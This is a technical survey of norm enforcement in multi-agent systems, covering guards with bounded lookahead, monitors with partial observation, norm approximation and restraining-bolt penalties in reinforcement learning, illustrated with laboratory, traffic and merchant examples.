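A monitor reports a violation but does not stop it. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies guards, which block steps that would lead to a violation. A guard maps each history to the states that may come next.

Four definitions describe how well a guard works:

- A guard is *deadlock-free* if it leaves at least one next state after every history that it permits.
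- A deadlock-free guard *enforces* a norm if every run it permits complies with the norm.
- Enforcement is *perfect* if the guard also permits every compliant run.
- Enforcement is *optimal* if no other deadlock-free guard permits all the same runs and more while still enforcing the norm.

The first condition excludes a guard that blocks everything, which would be useless. Perfect enforcement removes the violations and nothing else, so it is also optimal.

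Alechina and colleagues use a two-state system to show that some norms can be enforced but not perfectly. In *s0*, *p* is false, and the system can stay there or move to *s1*. In *s1*, *p* is true, and the system stays there forever. A run may begin in either state. For example, *p* could mean that a report is on file. The norm is F *p*, "eventually *p*", so only the run that stays in *s0* forever violates it.

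A guard that always returns {*s1*} enforces the norm, since the system reaches *s1* by the second state at the latest, but it also forbids the compliant run *s0*, *s0*, *s1*, *s1*, …. Another guard, which lets the system choose freely in *s0*, permits every compliant run but also the run that never leaves *s0*.

No guard can do better. A perfect guard would have to permit a run that visits *s0* twice before moving on, another that visits it three times, and so on for every number. It would therefore have to allow one more visit after any number of visits, so it would never block the run that stays in *s0* forever, because a guard can stop a run only by blocking one of its steps.

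No guard is optimal either, because any guard that enforces the norm must limit the number of visits to *s0*, and a guard with a higher limit permits more runs while still enforcing the norm. To enforce "eventually", the designer has to choose a deadline, and every choice forbids some runs that the norm allows.

For any system and norm, a guard that permits every finite prefix of a run permits the whole run. Perfect enforcement is therefore possible only if every violating run has a finite prefix that the system cannot extend to a compliant run. Safety norms meet this condition in every system, but a liveness norm meets it only in systems that cannot delay the required behaviour forever, such as one that cannot stay in *s0*.

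### The canonical guard

The most permissive approach is to block a step only when it would make compliance impossible. The canonical guard does this. After a history *h*, it allows a next state *s* if at least one run of the system begins with *h*, continues with *s* and satisfies the norm φ. As a formula with past operators, its condition is that φ was true at the first instant:

P (¬Y true ∧ φ)

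Here P means "now or at some time in the past", and ¬Y true holds only at the first instant, which has no yesterday. (Alechina and colleagues write Y false for this second part, but by their own definition of Y that is never true.)

The canonical guard never blocks a compliant run, so if it enforces the norm, it does so perfectly. Alechina and colleagues prove that if the canonical guard doesn't enforce the norm, no guard can enforce it perfectly. If the canonical guard returns no next state after some history, every continuation of that history violates the norm, so no deadlock-free guard can enforce the norm from that point.

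The canonical guard fails for F *p*. Each time the system is in *s0*, staying there for one more step leaves compliance possible, so the guard allows it. The system can therefore stay in *s0* forever, which violates the norm.

### How far ahead a guard must look

The canonical guard considers complete infinite runs of the system. Alechina and colleagues ask what happens if it can look only a fixed number of steps ahead, which they call its window. Their example has six states:

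- From *s0*, the system can go to *s1* or *s4*.
- From *s1*, it can only continue to *s2* and then to *s3*, where it stays.
- From *s4*, it can only continue to *s5*, where it stays.

The fact *p* is true everywhere except in *s3*, and the norm is G *p*. With a window of three steps, a guard at *s0* detects that *s1* leads to *s3*, so it allows only the move to *s4*. With a window of two steps, the guard checks the path through *s1* only as far as *s2*, detects no violation, and allows it. One step later, *s3* is within the window and the guard blocks the only way forward. The system is now in deadlock, though it could have complied by going to *s4*.

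If we add states between *s1* and *s3*, the window has to grow by the same number. Some norms therefore need a window as long as the longest path in the system that visits no state twice. For G *p*, a window as long as the number of states is always enough. A path of that length must repeat a state, so it contains a loop. If *p* is true all along the path, the system can follow that loop forever without violating the norm.

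A designer can avoid long windows by listing the states to block before the run. The list starts with the states in which *p* is false. The designer then adds every state whose successors are all on the list, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the example, the list starts with *s3*, then gains *s2* and then *s1*. State *s0* stays off the list because *s4* is still available from there. During the run, the guard blocks any step to a listed state, so it only has to look one step ahead. Preparing the list takes time at most proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions.

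Alechina and colleagues state this one-step result for all "state-based" safety norms, which have the form G ψ, where ψ contains no temporal operator except "next". For some of these norms, however, a list of environment states is too coarse. Suppose the door must be shut one step after an alarm. An open door violates this norm only if an alarm came just before, so states with an open door need not be on the list. A guard that uses only the list would then allow the door to be open right after an alarm.

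The remedy is to list pairs from the recording product, where the norm state shows whether an alarm has just occurred. The list starts with the pairs in which the norm is already broken and grows in the same way. This works for every safety norm that has a finite acceptor, unless the initial pair ends up on the list, in which case no guard can enforce the norm from that pair.

For liveness norms, Alechina and colleagues propose a window based on the shortest path from an initial state to one that fulfils the norm. If there are several initial states, they take the longest of these shortest paths. For F *p*, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the length. But the window must count down from the start of the run. In their definition it moves forward with the system, which allows endless delay. Suppose an agent must pass through a waiting room to reach *p* and may stay there as long as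 it likes. The shortest path has two steps, so the window is two. At every step in the waiting room, the agent could wait once more and still reach *p* within the window, so the guard lets it wait forever.

### Checking that a guard never deadlocks

A designer who writes a guard by hand, as a formula that each next state must satisfy, needs to check that it always leaves a way forward. The difficulty depends on the formula:

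| Guard formula | Upper bound for checking freedom from deadlock |
|---|---|
| any formula with past and future operators | 2EXPTIME (double-exponential time) |
| at most one temporal operator, which refers to the past | PSPACE |
| no temporal operators | P (polynomial time) |

Guards such as "enter only states where the door is shut" are the easiest to check. An ordinary graph search can confirm that the initial state has an allowed successor and that no path through allowed states reaches one whose successors are all forbidden. For unrestricted formulas, Alechina and colleagues prove that checking whether a deadlock-free guard enforces a given LTL norm is PSPACE-hard and in 2EXPTIME.

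With unlimited lookahead, the canonical guard needs no separate deadlock check. It allows a state only if a compliant run passes through that state, and it will also allow the next state of that run. The designer only has to ensure that every initial state has a compliant run.

Agents that apply norms to themselves face the same difficulty. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes agents that adopt new norms while running and choose each action so that the current step complies. To save computation, the agents do not look ahead, so they can reach a conflict, where every available action breaks some norm. An agent that stops just before the violation is "weakly" compliant. For example, a rescue robot that halts in a doorway breaks no rule about leaving the room, but it does not carry out the rescue. "Strong" compliance requires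 the agent to carry on forever without a violation, which the paper proves is equivalent to the absence of conflicts.

### Prevention or sanctions

A system can impose sanctions by observing the run and working out who broke the norm, without a model of what else could have happened. A guard needs such a model because it must distinguish steps that leave compliance possible from steps that do not. If the model omits a real transition, a state that the guard treats as safe may lead straight to a violation.

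A guard also needs control over events. The guards of Alechina and colleagues can block any transition, but some events, such as a fire alarm, can't be prevented. The two earlier norms forbid leaving the bench during an experiment and staying there after an alarm. If an alarm can come at any time, a guard can rule out a violation only by preventing every experiment. A system of sanctions could let experiments go ahead and deal with the rare conflict when it occurs.

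The two methods also leave different choices to the agent. Under a perfect guard, an agent can still do anything that complies with the norm. What it loses is the option of breaking the norm for a good reason, such as entering the laboratory without approval to put out a fire. If the designer has overlooked such a case, the guard will block the right action, whereas under sanctions somebody can take the action and waive the fine afterwards. Prevention is better suited to harm that no fine can undo, as when an unapproved experiment releases a pathogen. (Later sections return to this choice for tool calls by language models.)

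*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) gives agents even more discretion by letting each one decide whether and how to sanction a violation. It also specifies sanctions separately from norms, so that designers can associate them with different norms. This makes the system more flexible, but an agent can no longer tell from the norm alone what sanction a violation will bring.

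Looking ahead can also change when a sanction is due. In the six-state example, *p* first becomes false in *s3*, but the last choice was at *s0*. A fine on arrival at *s3* therefore comes after two steps in which no agent could have acted differently. Imposing the fine on arrival at *s1* instead would place it directly after the choice, but would punish an agent for something that has not happened yet and, if the model is wrong, may never happen. Alechina and colleagues leave combining prediction with sanctions to future work.

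### Adding a deadline

Neither method handles "every experiment must eventually lead to a report" well. Unless it has a model that rules out a later report, a monitor never reaches a verdict that justifies a fine. A guard has to forbid some compliant runs. A deadline solves both problems by replacing the liveness norm with a safety norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues note that conditional norms with deadlines and sanctions are common in multi-agent systems research because they offer a reasonable compromise between expressiveness and ease of reasoning.

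In the laboratory with an archive, the agent can reach the archive only from the desk, and the deadline is three steps. The monitor is the countdown described above. It detects a missing report exactly three steps after the experiment, and a system of sanctions can then act. For a guard, we pair the countdown with the agent's location. When the agent reaches the bench, the pair is (*bench*, *3 left*). Filing a report takes two steps, one to the desk and one to the archive, so the agent has one step to spare.

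The guard's list contains the pairs in which the norm is already broken. It also contains (*bench*, *1 left*) and (*committee*, *1 left*), because the agent can no longer reach the archive in time from either place. The guard therefore lets the agent wait once, at the bench or at the desk. After that it blocks every step except those that lead to the archive. It permits exactly the runs that meet the deadline, so enforcement is perfect.

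But it is perfect only for the new norm. A report filed after four steps complies with the original norm but violates this one. A longer deadline permits more of the runs that comply with the original norm, but it also delays the verdict and gives the monitor more states. A deadline that is too short can change the norm entirely. If the agent had to file within one step, it could never do so in time after entering the bench, so the guard would have to forbid all experiments.

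## Monitors that see only part of what happens

The monitors described so far read every letter of the trace. Suppose instead that the laboratory's only monitor is a camera at the bench. It records experiments but not approvals, so a step at the committee looks the same as a step at the desk. An agent that submits a proposal, returns to the desk and starts an experiment leaves the same recording as one that waits twice and then starts an experiment, but only the second agent breaks the approval norm.

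### Tracking every state the norm might be in

The standard remedy is to track the set of possible norm states, as when converting a nondeterministic automaton to a deterministic one. For each observation, the monitor takes every letter that fits it, applies those letters to every state in the set, and collects the results. A blank step fits both ∅ and {approved}, so it leads from {*q0*} to {*q0*, *q1*}. If the camera then records an experiment, *q0* leads to *q2* and *q1* leads back to itself, which gives {*q1*, *q2*}.

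A monitor with a model of the laboratory can track pairs from the recording product in the same way.

| Step | Camera records | Possible norm states | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | *q0* | (*desk*, *q0*) |
| 1 | nothing | *q0*, *q1* | (*desk*, *q0*), (*committee*, *q1*) |
| 2 | nothing | *q0*, *q1* | (*desk*, *q0*), (*committee*, *q1*), (*desk*, *q1*) |
| 3 | experiment | *q1*, *q2* | (*bench*, *q1*), (*bench*, *q2*) |

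The set allows three verdicts:

- Certainly violated: the norm is broken in every state in the set.
- Certainly not violated: it is broken in none of them.
- Possibly violated: it is broken in some but not in others.

These verdicts depend on what may already have happened, unlike the three in the previous section, which depended on what could still happen. At steps 0 to 2 the norm is certainly not violated, and at step 3 it is possibly violated.

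The model of the laboratory can sometimes show whether a violation occurred. If the experiment appears at step 2 instead, the norm states alone still give {*q1*, *q2*}. But an agent needs two steps to visit the committee and return to the desk, so it cannot have obtained approval and reached the bench by step 2. The only possible pair is (*bench*, *q2*), so the violation is certain.

No recording after step 3 in the table can show which pair is correct, because both pairs allow the same moves and neither norm state changes again. An inspector could find out by reading the committee's file, provided the approvals in it are dated. Without dates, the inspector couldn't tell whether an approval came before or after the experiment.

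A guard's task is harder than a monitor's because it must decide whether to allow *start* while the set is still {*q0*, *q1*}. Blocking *start* stops agents who have approval, but allowing it lets through agents who don't.

As in that construction, the number of sets can grow exponentially, up to 2^*n* − 1 for a norm automaton with *n* states. Some norms come close to this limit. Suppose an agent must be at its desk exactly ten steps after an alarm sounds while the door is open, and further alarms during the countdown have no effect. Besides the violation state, the automaton needs an *idle* state and ten countdown states. If the monitor can observe the door and the agent but not the alarm, a given countdown state is possible exactly when the door was open at the corresponding one of the last ten steps. Even if the agent never leaves its desk, this gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets.

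A program that only runs the monitor does not need to build all these sets in advance. It can store one bit for each norm state, or for each pair if it uses a model, and update the bits at every observation.

### When a limited monitor is good enough

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, ask when a limited monitor can still check a given norm. They model a monitor as a function that maps each run to a set of candidates, which are the runs the monitor cannot rule out. The monitor reports a violation if every candidate breaks the norm, compliance if every candidate complies, and "indifference" otherwise. It is *sound* if it reports violations only on runs that violate the norm, *complete* if it reports a violation on every such run, and *sufficient* if it is both.

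A monitor is sound if its candidates include the actual run, because if every candidate breaks the norm, so does the actual run. Completeness is harder to achieve. The simplest monitor observes only whether a single temporal formula is true of the run. If some of the system's runs obey the norm and others break it, this monitor is sufficient only if its formula is equivalent, on the system's runs, to the norm or its negation.

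A designer can instead combine simpler monitors. The candidates of the combination are the runs that are candidates for every member. With *k* formulas, the combination divides the runs into at most 2^*k* classes, and it is sufficient exactly when no class contains both compliant and violating runs. In the laboratory, we could combine a monitor for F approved with one for F experiment. Both formulas are true whether the approval or the experiment comes first, so runs of both kinds fall into the same class and the combination is not sufficient.

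A traffic example from Bulling and colleagues shows a combination that works. Two cars approach a bottleneck in the road from opposite sides. The car from the right has priority, and the cars must never be on the bottleneck together. The left car can break the norm in three ways when it drives on:

- The right car is waiting and keeps waiting.
- The right car is already on the bottleneck and stays there.
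- The right car drives on at the same moment.

For each of these cases, one monitor checks whether the right car behaves in that way whenever the left car drives on. No single monitor is enough to detect a violation, because its formula is also true if the left car never drives on. The three together are enough, because all three formulas are true if the left car never drives on, exactly one is true if it breaks the norm, and none is true if it waits its turn and then drives on.

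Bulling and colleagues prove that checking whether a combination of monitors is sufficient is PSPACE-complete, and that checking whether a list of available monitors contains a sufficient combination is too. Both problems are therefore as hard as checking an LTL formula on a system.

If the norm is already an acceptor, a designer can use a simpler search to check whether a set-tracking monitor can always determine if the norm has been violated. The search follows two runs of the recording product side by side for as long as they produce the same observations. If it reaches a point where only one run has violated the norm, the monitor cannot distinguish the two runs at that point. With *n* reachable pairs, the search examines at most *n*² combinations, so at most 49 in the laboratory. With only the bench camera, it finds such a point after three steps. Adding a second camera at the committee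 removes that point.

### Changing the norm to fit the monitor

More cameras may be too expensive, so *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) keeps the monitor and changes the norm. Each norm has a condition that brings it into force, a description of what it requires or forbids, and a deadline. The monitor can answer a fixed list of yes-or-no queries about each state. An approximation is a norm that uses only these queries, and anything that violates it also violates the original norm. An approximation is optimal if it catches every violation that any other approximation catches.

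In one example, cars must not exceed 60 mph between positions 1 and 3 on a road. A car passes position 2 at 60, 70 or 80 mph, but the speed camera there can only tell whether it is going faster than 70. The designer therefore needs to replace the forbidden condition, "70 or 80", with one the camera can check. An *inner* approximation includes a camera reading only if the norm forbids every speed it covers, so here it includes only 80 mph. An *outer* approximation includes every reading that covers at least one forbidden speed, so here it includes all three speeds.

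| Speed at position 2 | Original norm | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | complies | not reported | wrongly reported |
| 70 mph | violates | missed | reported |
| 80 mph | violates | reported | reported |

Alechina and colleagues choose the inner approximation here so that nobody is punished unfairly, and they apply the same principle to every part of a norm. For both prohibitions and obligations, the condition gets an inner approximation, so the norm comes into force only when its condition certainly holds. A prohibition gets an outer approximation of its deadline, so it ends as soon as the deadline may have arrived. An obligation gets an outer approximation of what the agent must do and an inner approximation of its deadline, so the agent gets the benefit of the doubt on both.

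The approval norm also has this form, since it forbids experiments from the start until approval comes. With only the bench camera, any blank step after the start could be an approval, so the approximate ban ends at the first blank step. This assumes that approval never comes at the start or during an experiment. The approximation catches an agent that starts an experiment immediately, but misses one that waits for a step first. Tracking pairs catches both, because it uses the distances in the laboratory. Alechina and colleagues avoid relying on such details, so that a small change in the environment does not lead to unfair punishment. Their approximations must work in every system that satisfies some general background facts, such as that a car has only one speed at a time.

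The construction can take exponential time, though the designer has to do it only once for each norm and monitor. Alechina and colleagues show that the problem is at least as hard as interpolation, a standard problem in logic whose solutions can be exponentially long if a common cryptographic assumption holds.

Agents can learn from an approximate norm what the system will enforce. But a driver who knows the approximate speed limit can drive at 70 without risking a fine, and a newcomer who inferred the limit from the fines would wrongly conclude that 70 is legal.

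### Reconstructing unseen actions

Some norms, such as laws and contracts, cannot be changed to suit the monitor. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) change neither the norm nor the cameras, and instead infer what the unobserved agents must have done. In their example, robots move between offices, and no robot may enter an office that another robot occupies at the start of the step. Every robot moves at every step, but only some corridors have cameras.

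Robot 1 begins in office *a*, robot 2 in *d* and robot 3 in *e*. In the first step, robot 1 moves to *b* in front of a camera, while the other two both move to *a* unobserved. A monitor that uses only the recorded moves finds no violation in this step. But in the next step, a camera records robot 3 leaving *a*, so robot 3 must have moved there from *e* in the first step, when robot 1 began in *a*. Robot 2 could have left *d* only for *a* or *e*, which were both occupied at the start of that step. Robot 2 therefore broke the norm too, although the monitor cannot tell which office it entered.

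Criado and Such compare two ways of drawing such conclusions. Full reconstruction searches for every combination of unobserved actions that fits the known facts and accepts the actions that appear in all of these combinations. This can take exponential time. Approximate reconstruction considers each agent's possible actions separately, which takes polynomial time but can miss conclusions that depend on how several agents' actions fit together. It also reports a violation when an agent's possible actions are all forbidden, as with robot 2.

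The approximate method was tested in simulations with 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots, with corridors and cameras placed at random. Each simulation ran for 100 steps and was repeated 100 times. The table gives the percentage of violations each method detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Recorded moves only | Reconstruction, action known | Reconstruction, action unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
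| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

The last two columns can be added together, so with cameras in 40% of the corridors, reconstruction raised detection from 31% to 52%. Full reconstruction was also feasible in smaller buildings with at most ten offices and five robots. With the same share of cameras there, recorded moves revealed 32% of the violations and full reconstruction revealed 68%. Approximate reconstruction revealed 67%, plus another 5% with the action unknown.

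Reconstruction helps more when agents have fewer choices. In large buildings with the fewest possible corridors, approximate reconstruction raised detection from 51% to 98%. With a corridor between every two offices, detection rose only from 42% to 56%. Full reconstruction had a clearer advantage in a second set of experiments, which used random actions and norms and in which some actions required or excluded others. With up to five agents and a 20% chance of observing each action, it detected 50% of violations, compared with 37% for the approximate method and 23% for recorded actions alone.

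The simulated agents chose their actions at random. An agent trying to hide a violation could wait until an innocent action would also fit the recording, so the monitor would probably detect a smaller share of violations. The method also requires an accurate model in which only the agents' actions change the environment. If someone carried a robot to another office, the monitor could report a move the robot never made. These norms depend only on the present state, so a monitor for the approval norm would have to keep the norm's state as an additional fact.

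A monitor may also be able to choose which agents to observe. Criado and Such (2016), in *Selective Norm Monitoring*, rank agents by how many of their available actions would be relevant to a norm, and by how certain the monitor is of this. They tested the method on simulated doctors subject to more than 2,900 real US rules on patient confidentiality. A monitor that observed 20% of the doctors at random detected 20% of violations, while one that used the ranking to choose the same share detected 33%. When both observed 80% of the doctors, the random monitor detected 80% of violations and the ranking monitor 95%.

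### Contracts and trusted observers

The methods above assume that observations may be incomplete but are never false. The parties to a contract, however, may gain by reporting falsely or keeping silent. In *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms*, Modgil, Oren and colleagues therefore separate three roles: observers report facts, a monitor determines the status of each norm, and a manager imposes sanctions.

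The monitor represents each norm as a transition network with five states: *abstract*, *activated*, *violated*, *not violated* and *expired*. When an order arrives, for example, the monitor makes a copy of the network for that order and moves the copy to *activated*. The copy then moves to *violated* or *not violated*, and may switch between them until the norm expires. Because each order has its own copy, carrying out one order does not count as carrying out another. The automaton for the filing norm had no separate copies, so one filing covered every finished experiment.

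The monitor checks for violation transitions before expiry transitions. Suppose a traffic warden must post a penalty notice or call a tow truck before leaving the scene. Leaving without doing either violates the norm and also makes it expire. If the monitor checked for expiry first, it would record the obligation as fulfilled.

Modgil and colleagues require the parties to agree in advance on which facts count as fulfilling or violating each norm and on whom they trust to report them. Suppose a buyer's finance department must pay a supplier. If a message saying "paid" counts as payment, the department can avoid a sanction by sending the message without the money. If only the supplier's report counts, the supplier can cause an unjust sanction by keeping silent. A bank that both sides trust could report the payment instead.

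Modgil and colleagues built a prototype for an aircraft-engine contract that requires a service site to repair each engine within seven days and forbids it to order parts from a certain manufacturer. The monitor gave the expected verdicts in four scenarios, which shows that the design can work but not how it performs with many parties or unreliable reports. The prototype counts the site's own message as proof of repair, which Modgil and colleagues describe as unwise because the site could send the message without repairing anything.

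The prototype treats an event that no observer reports as one that did not happen. If the repair message goes missing, the monitor therefore reports a violation by a site that did its work, and if a report of a forbidden order goes missing, it misses a real violation. A set-tracking monitor would keep both possibilities open, but many contracts would then end with the verdict "possibly violated". Modgil and colleagues mention an earlier approach by Daskalopulu and co-authors that accepts fallible observers and combines their conflicting reports to estimate the most likely state of the contract.

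### Sharing the work of monitoring

A central monitor can become a bottleneck in a large system. In *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, Testerink, Dastani and Meyer instead use a network of monitors that share their observations. In the laboratory, one monitor could observe the committee and another the bench. Neither can check the approval norm alone, but the committee's monitor needs to send only one message, when the committee approves the experiment. The message must either arrive before the bench monitor gives its verdict or carry a timestamp so that the bench monitor can correct a mistaken verdict. If the message never arrives, the bench monitor may report an approved experiment as a violation.

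The agents can also monitor each other if they have a reason to. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a payment scheme for a website where agents post content and some posts break the rules. An agent pays one token to post, and an agent that checks a post earns tokens only if it finds a violation. The scheme does not rely on fines, because an offender could avoid them by leaving and returning under another name.

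Suppose first that violations are accidental and occur in a fraction *b* of posts. A check that finds a violation earns 1/*b* tokens, so a check earns one token on average, the same as the price of a post. With 5% bad posts, the reward is 20 tokens. Agents volunteer to check whenever they have fewer than a certain number of tokens. The scheme keeps the total number of tokens constant by having randomly chosen agents receive the fees and pay the rewards. If there were too many tokens, nobody would need to volunteer, and if there were too few, agents could not afford to post. If there are enough agents and they are sufficiently patient, there is an approximate equilibrium in which every bad post is caught and no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens quickly became stable.

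If agents break the rules deliberately, perfect enforcement is impossible in equilibrium. If every bad post were caught, nobody would submit one, so checking would take effort and never earn a reward. Agents would then claim to have checked without doing so, and bad posts would become profitable again.

The designer can still make violations as rare as desired. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and an undetected bad one is worth κ > 1. The system waits until an agent has submitted a post, then has it checked with probability 1 − 1/κ. A bad post escapes checking with probability 1/κ, so it is worth (1/κ) × κ = 1 on average, the same as a good one. If κ is 4, agents check three quarters of the posts. The designer also chooses a tolerable rate of bad posts and sets the reward to match, so a rate of 1% requires a reward of 100 tokens.

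This scheme needs evidence that others can verify with almost no effort. A forbidden image is enough to prove a violation, but a violation of the approval norm is harder to prove, because the accuser must show that no approval came before the experiment. That would require a complete record of the committee's decisions, which somebody would have to keep and the others would have to trust.

The methods differ in what they take on trust and in what they cost:

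| Method | What must be trustworthy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking possible norm states | the observations, and the model if there is one | one bit per norm state or pair, and unresolved cases |
| Approximating the norm | the answers to the queries and the background facts | missed violations, and a possibly exponential construction |
| Reconstructing actions | the recordings and the model of possible actions | a search at every step, exponential if full |
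| Contract monitoring | the observers and monitors that the parties choose | a trusted observer for every relevant fact |
| Sharing observations | every monitor in the network | messages between monitors |
| Paying agents to monitor | signatures on posts and evidence of violations, but not the agents' goodwill | the effort of checking, which agents accept in return for tokens |

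## Penalising violations in reinforcement learning

So far, we have taken the agents' behaviour as given and asked how to judge or block it, but many agents learn their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to prefer the actions that earn the most reward. A designer can teach such an agent a norm by subtracting from its reward whenever the norm automaton detects a violation.

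### Why the learner needs the norm's state

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set *S* of states
- a set of available actions for each state
- a function Pr(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that gives the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1

A policy chooses an action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*t*. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead is worth 8.1.

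In this model, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so at least one optimal policy needs to look only at the current state. Q-learning, a standard method, relies on this. It keeps a table with one estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state and action. After a step to *s′* with reward *r*, it makes the update

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α (*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)),

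where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. The agent does not need to know the probabilities or rewards in advance.

A penalty for breaking the approval norm does not fit this model. Suppose the laboratory agent earns 10 points each time it starts an experiment and loses *p* points if it does so without approval. The table has a single entry for *start* at the desk, but the reward is 10 after histories that include approval and 10 − *p* after those that don't. Like a static norm, a policy that depends only on the environment state must treat these histories alike.

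The remedy is the recording product, with rewards attached. In the version that Neufeld and colleagues use, a state (*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ, *s*) contains the state of every norm automaton and the environment state. The agent has the same actions as in *s*, and they lead to each *s′* with the same probabilities as before. At each step, every automaton reads the label of *s* together with the action. The reward is

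*R′*(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ, *s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *r*ᵢ,

where the sum covers the automata that end the step in an accepting state. Each *r*ᵢ is a number that the designer attaches to formula *i*, positive for a reward and negative for a penalty.

An optimal policy for this extended process is also optimal for the original problem. As in any recording product, each run of the environment corresponds to exactly one run of the extended process, and here the two runs have the same probability and rewards. Every policy for the original problem, even one that uses the whole history, therefore has a counterpart of equal value in the extended process, and vice versa. Since the extended process is an ordinary Markov decision process, it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. To follow that policy in the real environment, the agent runs the automata as it acts and uses their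 states and its own to look up each action.

In the laboratory example, we can calculate how large the penalty must be. With γ = 0.9, an agent that already has approval and alternates between *start* and *return* has a value of 10/(1 − 0.81), or 52.6. An agent that must first submit a proposal reaches the same position two steps later, so its value is 0.81 × 52.6 = 42.6. An agent that never seeks approval and incurs the penalty every time has a value of (10 − *p*)/0.19. Obeying is therefore better if *p* is above 1.9. A small penalty is enough because approval takes only two steps. If it took 20, the penalty would have to exceed 8.8.

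### Rewarding compliance

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues used positive rewards in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018). A restraining bolt, named after a *Star Wars* device that restricts a droid's actions, is a set of LTLf formulas, each with its own reward. The agent receives a formula's reward whenever the history so far satisfies that formula.

The bolt can use facts that the agent cannot observe. In one example, a robot serving drinks and snacks at a party can observe where people are, but not their ages or what they have already received. The bolt has access to those hidden facts, but passes on only the states of its automata and the extra rewards. De Giacomo and colleagues argue that the agent can still learn an optimal policy. This holds only if the hidden facts do not help to predict the next step once the agent's state and the automata's states are known. Their proof does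 not establish this condition in general. For example, if the ethics committee met only on alternate days, an agent that could not see the calendar might submit its proposals on days when the committee was not meeting.

The method worked in simulations. An agent playing the video game Breakout learned to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. After about a minute of simulation, the party robot learned to bring each of two guests one drink and one snack without serving alcohol to minors.

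An agent with a task to complete receives a reward when it makes progress or finishes. Under a conditional norm, the agent instead receives a reward at every step without a violation, even if nothing has triggered the norm.

Neufeld and colleagues show the consequences with a small version of their merchant's world. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, where bandits attack. A rock, a tree and the market lie ahead. Extracting ore or wood earns 50 points, and each item delivered to the market earns 100. The norm forbids cutting wood, and the bolt pays *r* for each step in compliance. They compare three policies:

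| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Obey: deliver only ore | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + *r*(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Disobey: deliver ore and wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + *r*(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − *r*γ⁴ |
| Stall: make 15 hopeless attempts to escape, then lose 50 points | *r*(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ |

Obeying is better than disobeying if *r* > 50 + 100γ⁶. The right-hand side is what the wood is worth when the merchant reaches the tree: 50 points at once and 100 more six steps later. With γ = 0.9, it comes to 103.14. Obeying is better than stalling if

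*r* < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)),

which comes to 59.99. No value of *r* meets both conditions.

The lower limit is doubtful, though. In the table, the merchant loses *r* for only one step when it disobeys. But by the paper's definitions, the automaton for "never cut wood" stays in a rejecting state after a violation, so the merchant would lose *r* for all six remaining steps. The limit then falls to about 22, and a reward of 40 would make obeying the best of the three policies.

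Even so, the agent would waste time. With a reward of 40, the obedient policy is worth about 336 points. If the merchant first makes one hopeless attempt to escape and then obeys, it collects an extra 40 at once and delays the rest by a step, for a total of 40 + 0.9 × 336, or about 342. So it gains by putting off its work for as long as the bandits let it. Neufeld and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles this way in their experiments.

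### Penalising violations instead

The alternative, the normative restraining bolt, replaces each compliance formula with a violation specification and each reward *r*ᵢ with a penalty −*r*ᵢ. In the small example, stalling now earns nothing and ends with the loss of 50 points, so it is always worse than obeying. Any penalty above 103.14, however large, makes obeying better than disobeying.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on a larger map. Without norms, the merchant learned to take the route with the most resources and to fight in the dangerous areas. They then trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms, with the resets and exceptions described earlier.

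| Norms | Penalties | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of dangerous areas. If attacked in one, surrender the goods. | 5 for entering, 120 for not surrendering | Surrendered the goods in the area it could not avoid and went around the other |
| Do not cut wood, except when carrying none. | 100, cancelled by a credit of 100 when the exception applies | Cut wood once |
| Reach the market before sunset. | 50 | Took a shorter, less profitable route |

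In the first study, they configured the environment so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market.

The penalties are in the same points as the merchant's earnings, and each has to outweigh what the merchant would gain from the violation. Its size therefore does not depend only on how serious the violation is. If the price of wood doubled, a penalty of 100 might no longer stop the merchant from cutting it. Neufeld and colleagues found their penalties by trial and error.

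Designers can also write the penalties directly into a Mealy machine. In *Reward Machines and Norms*, Alechina and Logan (2025) describe a *reward machine*, which outputs a number at each step instead of the set of illegal actions that the earlier Mealy machines output. Their example is a railway simulation in which two trains block each other if they enter the same stretch of track from opposite directions. The norm requires one of them to turn off in time onto another track that still leads to its destination. Because the machine does not refer to a particular destination, designers can use it to teach each train separately.

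### Computing the penalties from an order of priority

A designer may know which norms matter most without knowing how many points to deduct for violating each. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld and colleagues therefore use multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), treating each norm as a separate objective. Each objective has its own table of estimates and its own reward, which is −1 when the agent violates that norm and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of these estimates.

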